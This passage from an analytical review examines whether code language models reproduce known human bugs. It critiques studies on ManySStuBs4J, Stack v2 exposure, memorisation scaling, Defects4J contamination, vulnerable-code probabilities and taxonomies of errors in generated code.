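They infer that bugs written by Codex might take developers longer to fix. They also cite earlier work on ManySStuBs4J in which programmers fixed their own bugs in a median of 4 days but took 136 days to fix someone else's, and people who use a model's code did not write it themselves. The inference is speculative because the commit counts describe the history of the human bugs, and nobody measured how long it takes to find a copy that a model has written. The number of commits also doesn't show how hard a bug was to fix, since it depends partly on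 how busy the project was.

A simpler explanation is that some bugs resemble normal code, so reviewers are likely to overlook them and models trained on normal code are likely to write them. Long-lived bugs also have more time to spread into training data, which could produce the same pattern without any such resemblance.

The probabilities Codex assigned to its own completions fit the first reading. Completions that matched a bug were about as probable as those that matched a fix, and both were more probable than those that matched neither. A coding tool could therefore use low probability to flag unusual lines, but not to tell these bugs from their fixes. Because the comparison is between completions at different places in the code, it does not show how Codex would rank a bug and its fix at the same place.

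### Adding a comment before the bug

Programmers often describe code in comments, so the researchers tested whether a comment placed just before the bug would help. They generated the comments with CodeTrans, a model that describes code in plain language. For Davinci, the number of fixes reproduced rose from 2,267 to 5,149 and the ratio fell from 1.96 to 1.03. The ratio fell for the other eight models too. With a comment, the 160-million-parameter PolyCoder had a lower ratio than Davinci without one, so the researchers concluded that adding a comment helps more than using a larger model.

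This conclusion has a serious problem. CodeTrans wrote each comment from the neighbouring statements and the *fixed* line, so the comment could reveal the answer. A programmer about to make a mistake would not have such a comment. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with comments that CodeTrans wrote from the *buggy* line. The table gives the bug-to-fix ratio in all three conditions, with the last column calculated from the reported changes in the counts.

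| Model | No comment | Comment from the fixed line | Comment from the buggy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder 160M | 2.10 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| PolyCoder 400M | 1.98 | 1.57 | 2.23 |
| PolyCoder 2.6B | 1.87 | 1.45 | 2.13 |
| CodeGen 350M | 1.94 | 1.51 | 2.20 |
| CodeGen 2B | 1.49 | 1.19 | 1.72 |
| CodeGen 6B | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| CodeGen 16B | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| Codex Cushman | 2.06 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
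| Codex Davinci | 1.96 | 1.03 | 1.56 |

Comments from the buggy line raised the ratio above its starting point for all seven PolyCoder and CodeGen models. The comments clearly carried information about the line they came from, which seems to explain most of their benefit for these models. For the two Codex models, the ratio fell even with the buggy comments. Jesse and colleagues take this as a sign that large, well-trained models benefit from any relevant comment, even a mistaken one. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the ratio rose for the largest CodeGen model, which is probably bigger than Cushman.

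Codex looks worse in the raw counts. Davinci reproduced 20% more bugs with comments from the fixed line than with no comment, and 36% more with comments from the buggy line. Its ratio of fixes to bugs improved only because fixes rose even faster. Both kinds of comment describe roughly what the next line does, so the model is more likely to match either version exactly.

The study also gives inconsistent figures for Davinci without comments. In a chart that breaks down the fixes by type of bug, the numbers with comments from the fixed line add up to the reported total of 5,149. The numbers without comments add up to 3,741, not the reported 2,267. The ratios given for each type imply about 5,670 reproduced bugs without comments, for an overall bug-to-fix ratio of about 1.5. The researchers do not mention the discrepancy.

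If the chart is right, the comments from the fixed line lowered the ratio from 1.5 to 1.03, a much smaller improvement, and the comments from the buggy line did not help Davinci. Davinci would also have a clearly lower ratio than Cushman, so Codex would no longer be an exception to the trend with model size. Only Cushman's results would then support the claim that even mistaken comments help.

Two other prompts also cast doubt on the low starting figure. Putting the instruction "Fix bugs in the below function" at the top of the file raised the share of Davinci's completions that matched either version from 40% to 65%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a general instruction. The chart's figures imply a starting share of about 56%, which would make the effect smaller.

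The other prompt began with the exact bug and its fix, labelled as buggy and fixed. With this prompt, Davinci reproduced more of the known bugs (6,565) than the fixes (6,055). This looks like context imitation, since the prompt also contained the buggy line.

A better control would have CodeTrans write comments from the surrounding code alone, without seeing either version of the line. Without that control, the experiment shows that describing the correct line helps a model write it, but not how much an ordinary comment would help.

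### What a ratio above 1 means

Every test case is a place where a person made a mistake, so the original programmers would score 16,899 bugs and no fixes. Compared with them, a model avoids an error each time it reproduces a fix, and Jesse and colleagues stress this benefit as well as the risk. But the test leaves out the lines that people wrote correctly, where a model might introduce new bugs. Those lines are far more numerous, since Karampatsis and Sutton found only about one simple, stupid bug per 1,600 to 2,500 lines. A ratio of 1.30 therefore does not mean that a model writes more bugs than correct code in everyday use.

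The ratio does indicate whether models make the same mistakes as people. If a model made unrelated slips on 1% of lines and wrote the rest correctly, it would write the correct line at least 99 times for every known bug it reproduced in this test, because its slips would be no more likely where programmers had erred, and not every slip would match the known bug. The real models reproduced at least as many bugs as fixes, so their errors are strongly linked to human ones. The averaging that removes individual blunders evidently fails at many of these places, whether because programmers share the mistake, the preceding code does not reveal the right answer, or the model saw the buggy file in training.

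Part of the excess of bugs probably comes from the matching itself. For some types of bug, the fix adds something to the buggy line, such as a further condition or another argument, so the buggy version is shorter and easier to match exactly. With comments from the fixed line, Davinci reproduced about 6 bugs for every correct version where the fix added an alternative condition to an `if`, and about 4 where it added a further requirement or an argument. The ratio was only 0.31 where the fix replaced one operand with another. Leaving out the three types in which the fix adds something lowers Davinci's overall ratio with these comments from 1.03 to about 0.8. The overall ratio therefore depends heavily on the mix of bugs in the collection, so comparing models on the same cases is safer than drawing conclusions from the absolute number.

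### Newer models on the same cases

All nine models date from 2022 or earlier, before the extensive reinforcement learning on programming tasks that helps shape current models. They completed files rather than following requests or running tests.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, repeated the test on the same 16,899 cases with five newer open models. These were three versions of StarCoder2 (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters), JetBrains's Mellum-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters). All five reproduced bugs considerably more often than fixes.

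Unlike CodeGen, which improved steadily with size, StarCoder2 gave very similar results at all three sizes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that more parameters alone may not overcome biases in the training data. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the two smaller models were trained on 17 programming languages and the largest on more than 600.

The method also differed, so the numbers cannot be compared directly. The researchers drew five completions per case at a temperature of 0.8 and recorded whether any matched the bug, the fix or both, while Jesse and colleagues recorded only the top completion. More attempts at a higher temperature give a model more chances to produce each version, which could make a small difference between model sizes harder to see in the repetition.

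*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports roughly one correct completion for every buggy one on a different set of Java bugs, averaged over models that included GPT-4o. No one appears to have published results of the ManySStuBs4J test for a frontier model from 2026, and the largest model in the 2026 repetition is slightly smaller than the largest CodeGen model from 2022.

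## Bugs the model saw in training and bugs it did not

A model that writes a known human bug may be repeating code from its training data, or it may be making the same mistake independently. The nine-model test could not separate these explanations, because nobody had checked which of the 16,899 bugs and fixes the models had seen. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did check this for their five newer models. They chose models trained on Stack v2, a public collection of code, and searched it for the buggy and fixed versions of every case. They use "exposure" to mean whether a version was in the training data.

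### Searching 68 terabytes of code

Stack v2 is too large to search directly for tens of thousands of snippets, so the researchers used a compressed record of it made with a tool called Data Portraits. The tool cuts each file into consecutive sequences of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks. A hash function, which turns text into a number, assigns each sequence to positions in a long row of bits, and the tool sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, the tool checks whether all the bits at its positions are 1. The row of bits, called a Bloom filter, takes up 90 gigabytes. It finds every sequence it has stored, but it also wrongly reports a match for about 0.1% of sequences it has not stored, because other sequences have set the same bits.

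Al-Kaswan and colleagues extended statements shorter than 99 characters to that length by including the code on both sides. The stored sequences start only at every 50th character, so a shorter query could fall across the boundary between two of them and match neither. Any 99-character stretch contains at least one complete stored sequence.

This padding probably causes more errors than the Bloom filter. The matching sequence always covers at least half of the statement, but a bug and its fix often differ by only a character or two, and that difference may be in the other half. Both versions then match, even if the collection contains only one. The test can also miss a line that is in the collection if the code around it differs. "Neither seen" therefore means that neither version appeared in these surroundings, and a common condition such as `i <= n` may still occur in thousands of other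 files.

The record also differs from each model's training data. The two smaller StarCoder2 models were trained on a filtered version of Stack v2 with about 87 million files, compared with 583 million in the full collection. If the record covers the full collection, as its description suggests, some lines that count as seen were never in those models' training data. Mellum and SmolLM3 were also trained on other sources. All these errors put some lines in the wrong group, so the true effect of exposure is probably larger than the measured effect.

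### Fixes were more common than bugs in the training data

| Version found in Stack v2 | Cases | Share | Mean commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The collection contained 4,504 of the fixes and 3,278 of the bugs. This difference makes sense because a project keeps the fixed line, and later copies inherit it. If models repeated whichever version was more common in training, they would write more fixes than bugs.

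The bugs that appeared without their fix had lasted longest, on average, in their original projects. This supports the hypothesis that Codex reproduced long-lived bugs because they had more time to spread into training data. A few very busy projects probably inflate these averages, since the medians in the Codex comparison were far lower.

These cases are a special sample, because somebody found and fixed every bug in them. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked at Stack v2 as a whole, matching its files against World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. A newer version existed for 17.3% of the files. Of those files, 17.3% had a newer version whose commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error". About 3% of all the files had therefore received a bug fix after the version in Stack v2. In the filtered version that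 the smaller StarCoder2 models used, the figure was about 1.5%.

The filtered version also contained 19,944 files with security flaws that later versions of those files had fixed. The flaws covered 6,947 entries in CVE, a public list of known vulnerabilities. Many of the fixes were old. The median date of all the updates Jahanshahi and Mockus found was June 2020, about four years before Stack v2 came out.

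Jahanshahi and Mockus's keyword method is rough. Of the 20 changes they checked by hand, 3 were not clearly bug fixes, and the method misses fixes described in other words. A file with one known bug is mostly correct code, so the share of buggy lines must be much lower than 3%. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether models learn bugs from these files.

### What the models wrote

For each case, Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave the models up to 2,048 tokens of preceding code. They drew the five completions with top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They then compared the matches across the exposure groups.

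All the models matched the bug alone more often than the fix alone in every exposure group, even when only the fix was in the training data. StarCoder2 matched the bug most often when only the bug was in the data, about as often when both versions were, and least often when neither was. Having only the fix in the data made StarCoder2 slightly more likely to write it, but made little or no difference for SmolLM3.

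Models therefore reproduce a bug more often when it appears in their training data, but exposure cannot be the only reason they write human bugs. In two thirds of the cases, the search found neither the bug nor the fix, and the models still wrote the bug more often than the fix. They seem to have made the programmer's mistake in these cases without having been trained on it.

The effect of exposure is also uncertain because the researchers grouped existing cases and did not control what the models saw. Bugs that reached the training data without their fixes had usually survived for a long time, and a model might often write such long-lived bugs even if it had never seen them.

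The fix was also longer than the bug more often in the fix-only cases (59%) than in the bug-only cases (48%), measured in StarCoder2-7B tokens. A longer line is harder to match exactly, so the comparison may understate how much it helps to have seen a fix. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it includes the bugs.

### Does the model "know" the fix?

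Samples show only some of what a model might write. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the probability of every token in the bug and in the fix, given the same preceding code. They summarised these probabilities with several scores, two of which lead to opposite conclusions. If a line has $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, these are

$$\text{minimum score}=\min_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

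A high minimum score means the line contains no very surprising token, and a low perplexity means its tokens are likely on average. The table gives the share of cases in which each score favoured the fix over the bug.

| Score and model | Only fix seen | Only bug seen | Both seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, StarCoder2-7B | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Minimum, SmolLM3 | 72% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
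| Perplexity, StarCoder2-7B | 62% | 44% | 51% | 57% |
| Perplexity, SmolLM3 | 54% | 44% | 49% | 56% |

The minimum score favoured the fix in every group, and did so in 77% to 79% of the bug-only cases across three models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. If so, a better way of choosing tokens might remove many bugs without further training.

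The minimum score can rank two lines differently from the model's probability of writing them. At temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, that probability is the product of the line's token probabilities. Suppose the bug has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the fix has three with 0.3 each. The fix has the higher minimum score, 0.3 against 0.1, but the model will write the bug three times as often, because the products are 0.081 for the bug and 0.027 for the fix. Perplexity ranks them correctly, since it is lower for the bug (2.3) than for the fix (3.3).

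Perplexity is closer to the probability used in sampling because it includes every token's probability and adjusts only for length. When only the bug was in the training data, perplexity favoured the bug in 56% of cases for both models in the table, so by this measure the model had no hidden knowledge of the fix to lose in sampling in most of these cases. The claim that sampling loses such knowledge fits the unseen cases better, since perplexity favoured the fix in 56% to 57% of them although the samples contained more bugs. However, these percentages count every case equally, while exact matches come mainly from cases where one version is very likely.

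The minimum score also favoured the fix more often when the model had seen only the bug than when it had seen only the fix, which is the reverse of what a measure of knowledge should show. Length may explain part of this, because a longer line has more chances to contain an unlikely token, and the fixes in the fix-only group tended to be longer.

Ties are another problem. A bug and its fix often begin with the same tokens, which have the same probabilities in both versions. If the least likely token is one of these, the minimum scores are equal. Such ties seem to be common. For bugs that consist of a wrong number, Mellum's minimum score differed between the two versions in only 35 of the fix-only cases and 21 of the bug-only cases. A score based on the average token probability differed in 118 and 158. The researchers do not explain how their percentages treat ties, so the figure of 77% to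 79% may be based on a minority of the cases.

Mellum's reported perplexity result for bug-only cases is probably a mistake. It favours the fix in 58% of them, which would make Mellum an exception. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity and so must always favour the same version, but it favours the fix in only 47% of those cases. Mellum's perplexity figures for fix-only and bug-only cases are also identical to those for its "both" and "neither" cases, so someone may have copied them into the wrong table.

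### Errors that depend on memory

The effect of seeing a bug or its fix in training varied with the type of bug. When the bug was a wrong operator, such as `+` instead of `-`, the models favoured the fix whichever version they had seen. When it was a wrong number, they tended to favour the version they had seen. By the geometric mean, when Mellum had seen only the fix, it favoured the correct number in 87 cases and the wrong one in 31. When it had seen only the bug, it favoured the wrong number in 102 cases and the correct one in 56.

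A model can often work out the right operator from the surrounding code, but it can't tell from knowing Java whether a particular project needs a timeout of 30 or 60 seconds. A more capable model should therefore improve more on operator errors than on errors in project-specific values.

For a few types of bug, the models favoured the buggy version even when only the fix was in their data. One was a wrong unary operator, such as a missing `!` for "not", though Mellum's result there is based on very few examples (18 cases to 5).

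### Most human bugs are surprising

The models' tendency to write known bugs seems to conflict with older research on how predictable buggy code is. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) studied 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. The researchers used a much simpler language model, which counted short sequences of tokens in the rest of the project and in the file itself. They calculated each line's entropy, the average of $-\log_2 p_i$ over its tokens. Higher entropy means less predictable code.

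Buggy lines were less predictable than other lines, and fixing them made them more predictable. For fixes that removed at most two lines, entropy fell by about 1.5 to 1.6 bits per token, making each token roughly three times as likely on average. In the networking project Netty, for example, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times. Correcting the name lowered the line's entropy from 6.0 to 1.3.

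The effect was smaller for larger fixes, and some bugs showed the opposite effect. In one case, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line was easy to predict because the project already contained it, and correcting it raised the line's entropy by 5.75 bits.

The two sets of results are compatible if models reproduce mainly the predictable minority of bugs. A surprising slip has a low probability and seldom appears in a completion, while a copied line with a plausible but wrong name has a high probability. Ray and colleagues' model could also use the code after each line, where later uses of a variable often show which name was right. A model completing a file has only the code before the line it is writing.

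### Vulnerable code and its patches

Security flaws allow a similar comparison, but the result depends even more on the choice of score. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that six open models assigned to each version in 2,516 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from real projects. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters and no post-training.

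Their main finding is that the models are "misaligned" in about 92% of pairs, meaning that at least one of three scores favours the vulnerable version. The scores are perplexity, the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens, and the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Perplexity favoured the patch in 73% to 76% of pairs, depending on the model, but the summed log probability favoured it in only 15% to 16%.

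Length probably explains much of this disagreement. The patches were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer than the vulnerable code, depending on how each model divides text into tokens. In one example from the study, DeepSeek-Coder had a perplexity of about 5, so each extra token divides the total probability by about 5. A patch that is 70 tokens longer would be about 10^49 times less likely because of its length alone.

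Melo and colleagues reject this explanation because the difference in length barely correlated with which version won. But the correlation would be weak even if length decided most cases, because a patch that is somewhat longer usually loses, and making it even longer does not change the result. Comparing only pairs of equal length would be a better test.

They also argue that the summed score matters most because it determines what a model generates. That is true for the exact text of the two versions, but a programmer can write a safe version in many ways, and the chance of getting safe code is the total probability of all of them. The model also generates code one token at a time, so if the patch adds a length check, whether the model starts a check may depend on one or two tokens.

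Perplexity has the opposite weakness. A patch often repeats variable names from nearby lines, and these predictable tokens lower its average perplexity even if the model was unlikely to start writing the check the patch adds. The study therefore shows that models usually assign low perplexity to patched code, but not how often they would write the vulnerable version.

### Do larger models remember more bugs?

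If exposure to bugs in training encourages copying, a model that memorises more of its training data could copy more bugs. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share was also higher for passages that occurred more often in the data. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

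These figures come from a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, so they do not describe typical text. But they reflect memorization, not just better prediction. GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on different data, reproduced only about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters reproduced 40%. Larger GPT-2 models also did not reproduce more passages than smaller ones.

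Code models also memorise their training data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that this memorisation increases with model size and is strongest for simple, frequent snippets. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2 on 1,000 Java snippets that each had more than three duplicates in Stack v2. The 15-billion-parameter model reproduced 54.9% of them, but only 23.5% after further training on 20,000 other Java files. Later training can therefore weaken a model's memory of its earlier data, and may do the same for memorised bugs.

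The increase with size can be modest. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families, including the first generation of StarCoder. They gave StarCoder 32 tokens from each of 300,000 Java passages in its training data.

| StarCoder model | Java passages with the next 32 tokens reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
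| 1B | 59,360 | 19.8% |
| 3B | 63,976 | 21.3% |
| 7B | 68,861 | 23.0% |

Increasing the number of parameters sevenfold led to only 16% more memorised passages. Between model families, memorisation differed by a factor of up to 100 and depended heavily on the training data. More capable families did not necessarily memorise a larger share. For example, OLMo 3 memorised a smaller share than OLMo 2 with the same number of parameters, which Chen, Han and Miyao attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set.

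*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a sequence, and that large ones can memorise it after a single exposure. The experiments used random sequences and models already trained to memorise such sequences, so a bug that appears only once in ordinary training data may still have little effect on a model.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separated passages that a model had memorised from those it could reconstruct using common patterns. Larger models reproduced more text of both kinds, but the memorised share of that text generally fell. When a larger model writes a known bug, it may therefore have memorised the bug, or it may just be better at predicting what programmers write.

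Al-Kaswan and colleagues found similar results for StarCoder2 at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, although the larger models should copy more bugs if memorisation grows with size. The bug-to-fix ratio of CodeGen, by contrast, had fallen with size. Perhaps the larger StarCoder2 models memorise more bugs but also work out more fixes, so the two effects cancel. If so, bug matches should increase with size where the bug was in the training data, and fix matches should increase where neither version was. The researchers report no such pattern, and describe the three models' rates as comparable across the exposure groups.

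The difference between the families may also be smaller than it looks. CodeGen's ratio fell over a 46-fold increase in parameters, but StarCoder2's largest model is only five times the size of its smallest. Between 2 and 16 billion parameters, a range closer to StarCoder2's, CodeGen's ratio fell only from 1.49 to 1.30, a change that the five-sample method could easily miss. CodeGen's small models were also trained mainly on Python, so they may have been weak in Java and had more room to improve with size.

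The probabilities Melo and colleagues measured fit the StarCoder2 result. The patch had the lower perplexity in 74.6% of pairs for StarCoder2 at 3 billion parameters and 74.4% at 7 billion. For CodeLlama, the figures were 75.4% at 7 billion and 75.2% at 13 billion.

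## Historical Java defects, and errors that people rarely make

The models in the exposure study had at most 15 billion parameters, and the researchers could search a record of the models' training code. Nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can search those models' training code, so researchers have to infer from a model's output whether it has memorized a bug. Guo and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. When GPT-4o completed code at places where a programmer had once made a mistake, 82.61% of the lines they classed as buggy were exact copies of the old bug. For Gemma-7B, a much smaller open model, the figure was 15%.

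The rest of the study's data suggests that GPT-4o may have memorized this particular set of bugs, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that more capable models copy human bugs more faithfully.

### 546 defects from Defects4J

The bugs come from Defects4J, a collection of real defects in open-source Java projects that researchers often use to test bug-finding and repair tools. Guo and colleagues kept the 546 defects whose fix modified existing lines, and left out those whose fix added or deleted code. They gave each model the code before the buggy line and compared the first line it wrote with the buggy and fixed versions. One pair differs by a single character:

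```java
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null)   // the bug
iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null)   // the fix
```

GPT-3.5 wrote the bug. The original programmer may have copied a line that used `p1` and forgotten to change the name, like the programmer who left `maxChunkSize` in a copied line.

Lines that matched neither version exactly could still count as buggy or correct. The researchers measured the similarity of a generated line $s$ to a known line $t$ as

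$$\text{similarity}(s,t)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{LCS}(s,t)}{m}+1-\frac{\text{LED}(s,t)}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the length of the longer line, LCS is the length of the longest series of characters that occurs in both lines in the same order, and LED is the number of single-character edits that turn one line into the other. Identical lines score 1. A generated line that scored below 0.4 against both versions counted as neither. Other inexact lines counted as near the bug or near the fix, whichever was more similar.

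The table gives the number of completions in each class. The bug-to-fix ratio, calculated from these counts, uses exact matches only.

| Model | Exact fix | Near fix | Exact bug | Near bug | Neither | Exact share of buggy lines | Bug-to-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 97 | 26 | 119 | 274 | 17.93% | 0.87 |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 88 | 18 | 102 | 304 | 15.00% | 0.53 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 76 | 42 | 105 | 266 | 28.57% | 0.74 |
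| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 64 | 27 | 88 | 333 | 23.48% | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 101 | 91 | 87 | 142 | 51.12% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 107 | 59 | 95 | 218 | 38.31% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 151 | 26 | 152 | 32 | 185 | 82.61% | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 116 | 65 | 113 | 176 | 36.52% | 0.86 |

In the study's table, the share of bugs identical to the historical ones averages 36.7% across the seven main models. Pooling their completions gives 415 exact copies among 1,043 buggy lines, or 39.8%. The study's summary gives the share as 44.44%, which does not follow from the table. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the researchers tested separately, is close to the seven-model average.

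### Why correct and buggy lines came out even

With exact and near matches counted together, the models wrote between 0.79 (GPT-3.5) and 1.21 (StarCoder2) buggy lines for every correct one. Guo and colleagues conclude that models from CodeGen-350M to GPT-4o are about as likely to write a bug as correct code in these places.

The scoring probably explains part of this result. A bug and its fix are often almost the same text, so a line that matches neither is about equally similar to both, and one or two characters can determine its class. In the iterator example, `iterator2 = p2.getBounds()` would count as near the fix because it contains `p2`, although it calls the wrong method. If this happens with many near matches, the two counts will be similar however good the model is. Ten volunteers checked a sample of the classifications and agreed with only 76 of the 103 in the "near the fix" class.

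Exact matches avoid this problem, and their results are more favorable to the models. The seven main models reproduced 495 fixes and 415 bugs, and only GPT-4o reproduced more bugs than fixes, by one. In the test with single-statement Java bugs, every ratio of bugs to fixes was above 1. CodeGen with 350 million parameters had a ratio of 1.94 in that test and 0.87 in this one. One likely reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues left out fixes that add code, which had probably raised the ratios in the earlier test.

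The researchers also tried to remove errors by choosing among several completions. They took the line most similar to the other models' lines, asked a model to pick the best one, or used a separate model trained on 103,585 Java patches to choose. Of the chosen lines that resembled either the buggy or the correct version, an average of 51.0%, 48.9% and 47.5%, respectively, were closer to the correct one, about the same as for single models. Changing the temperature also made little difference to this share. If the models' errors were independent, taking the most typical line should have helped. That it didn't suggests that the models share many errors, although the score could also hide an improvement because it often depends on a one-character difference between the correct and buggy versions.

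The test is also an imperfect measure of capability. Guo and colleagues did not run any code, so a correct line with different wording could count as buggy, or as neither buggy nor fixed. They also told chat models to act as autocomplete and return only the continuation of the code, so a model that began by repeating the previous line would fail even if the rest of its answer was right. GPT-4 wrote 67 exact fixes and GPT-3.5 wrote 125, a difference that is hard to explain by programming ability.

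### Does GPT-4o remember the benchmark?

Guo and colleagues treat exact matches as a sign of memorisation. By that standard, GPT-4o had memorised 55.5% of the cases, counting bugs and fixes together. But short lines can match without memorisation. GPT-4o's correct lines were also exact matches about as often as its buggy ones (85% and 83%), so its high share of exact bugs does not show that it copies bugs more readily than fixes.

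There is still good reason to suspect memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) reports that 80% of an earlier version of Defects4J was in The Stack, a widely used public training collection. It also found that a CodeGen model predicted the next five tokens of the benchmark's code exactly 82% of the time, and CodeLlama-7B 64% of the time. But the CodeGen and CodeLlama models in Guo and colleagues' test copied few bugs exactly, so familiarity with the projects does not by itself produce a figure like GPT-4o's.

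A comparison with newer bugs is a better test. The *ConDefects* (2023) dataset contains faulty programming contest entries and their corrections, all submitted after September 2021, the cutoff for ChatGPT's training data at the time. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment on the Java entries with two models.

| Model and dataset | Exact fix | Exact bug | Near bug | Exact share of buggy lines | Bug-to-fix ratio |
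|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 151 | 152 | 32 | 82.6% | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o, ConDefects | 212 | 117 | 450 | 20.6% | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B, Defects4J | 34 | 18 | 102 | 15.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemma-7B, ConDefects | 145 | 112 | 465 | 19.4% | 0.77 |

The difference between the two models almost disappears on the contest entries, where 117 of GPT-4o's 567 buggy lines were exact copies, compared with 112 of Gemma's 577. Guo and colleagues present these results as confirming the first experiment because GPT-4o again produced fairly similar numbers of correct and buggy lines, but the two experiments' results for exact copying are very different.

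Memorisation of Defects4J would explain the drop, but the two datasets differ in more than age. Contest entries are short programs written in personal styles, which might make them harder to match exactly. Gemma's results count against this explanation, since its share of exact bugs rose slightly on the contest entries. GPT-4o's training data could also include some of the entries, which date from October 2021 to September 2023, since OpenAI released the model in 2024. Even then, one contestant's failed attempt would probably appear far less often in the data than a well-known benchmark.

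The researchers also had every model complete 546 ordinary lines of the same kinds, taken mostly from the same files. GPT-4o matched 33.5% of these exactly, but matched either the buggy or the fixed version at 55.5% of the defects. Every other model matched a smaller share of the defects than of the ordinary lines, even though either version counted as a match. This comparison supports memorisation, but if GPT-4o had only memorised the projects' files, it should have done about as well on their ordinary lines. It may have seen the defects themselves many times, because researchers publish and discuss the benchmark's bugs together with their fixes.

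GPT-4o's output may have differed in form from that of the other models. When Guo and colleagues sorted completions by type of statement, 78% of GPT-4o's fell into the "other" category, compared with 13% of GPT-3.5's, and they do not explain the difference. Until someone repeats the test, the 82.61% figure is weak evidence about capable models in general.

The results for the contest entries are more favourable to capable models. GPT-4o reproduced almost the same number of bugs as Gemma but 46% more fixes, so its bug-to-fix ratio was lower. Fixes had also increased much faster than bugs as the CodeGen models grew.

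### What the other errors look like

Between 26% and 61% of the completions on Defects4J resembled neither the bug nor the fix. Text matching cannot show what went wrong in them, or whether anything did. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) studied failures by hand. CodeGen, Codex and PanGu-Coder, another code model, had tried to write Python functions from real projects, working from a description. Tests had flagged 1,997 of the programs as faulty. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 333, and a third settled disagreements.

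They found ten types of error. The table gives each type's share of the labels for each model, and a program could have more than one label.

| Type of error | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | 22.8% | 24.1% | 15.0% |
| Missed a special case | 5.6% | 19.9% | 23.5% |
| Used a function or object that does not exist | 5.1% | 14.9% | 10.5% |
| Used a wrong or non-existent attribute | 7.6% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
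| Silly mistake, such as two identical branches | 14.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Added something nobody had asked for | 6.6% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| Left the code unfinished | 13.7% | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| Relied too much on an example in the prompt | 8.1% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Syntax error | 9.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Wrong type of input | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.6% |

Tambon and colleagues consider the first two types similar to human errors. In one case, Codex had to write a function that checks whether an address refers to the user's own computer. It listed the usual names and numbers but left out the computer's network name, the kind of case programmers often forget. One survey respondent said they would have overlooked a different address format in the same function.

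Other errors would be odd for a person to make. CodeGen wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did exactly the same thing. When Codex had to convert a list of file paths into search patterns, it passed each path to a nonexistent function, `find_path_to_glob`, whose name restated the task. In another program, Codex sorted a list when the description did not include sorting, which made the result wrong.

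The invented function may still come from imitating people. Programmers often call helper functions defined elsewhere in a project, so a call to a sensibly named helper is a likely next line. The programmer knows that the helper exists, but the model had only the description. To reduce the effect of this missing context, Tambon and colleagues excluded functions that depended on other code in the project. A model can therefore make this kind of error by copying how people write code, without copying any human bug.

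Tambon and colleagues judged which errors were human and which were not from their own experience and a survey of 34 developers, researchers and students, who rated how trivial each type of error was for a competent programmer. They did not collect bugs that people made on the same tasks. People may make some of the same errors while typing and correct them before anyone sees the code, since an editor would warn them about an undefined function, for example, whereas the models had no chance to check their work.

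In their review, Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that most types of bug in generated code also occur in human code. They single out hallucination, or invented content, as especially relevant to AI. Of the studies they reviewed, 83% reported functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, and 48% reported syntax errors. These percentages don't measure how often the models made each error.

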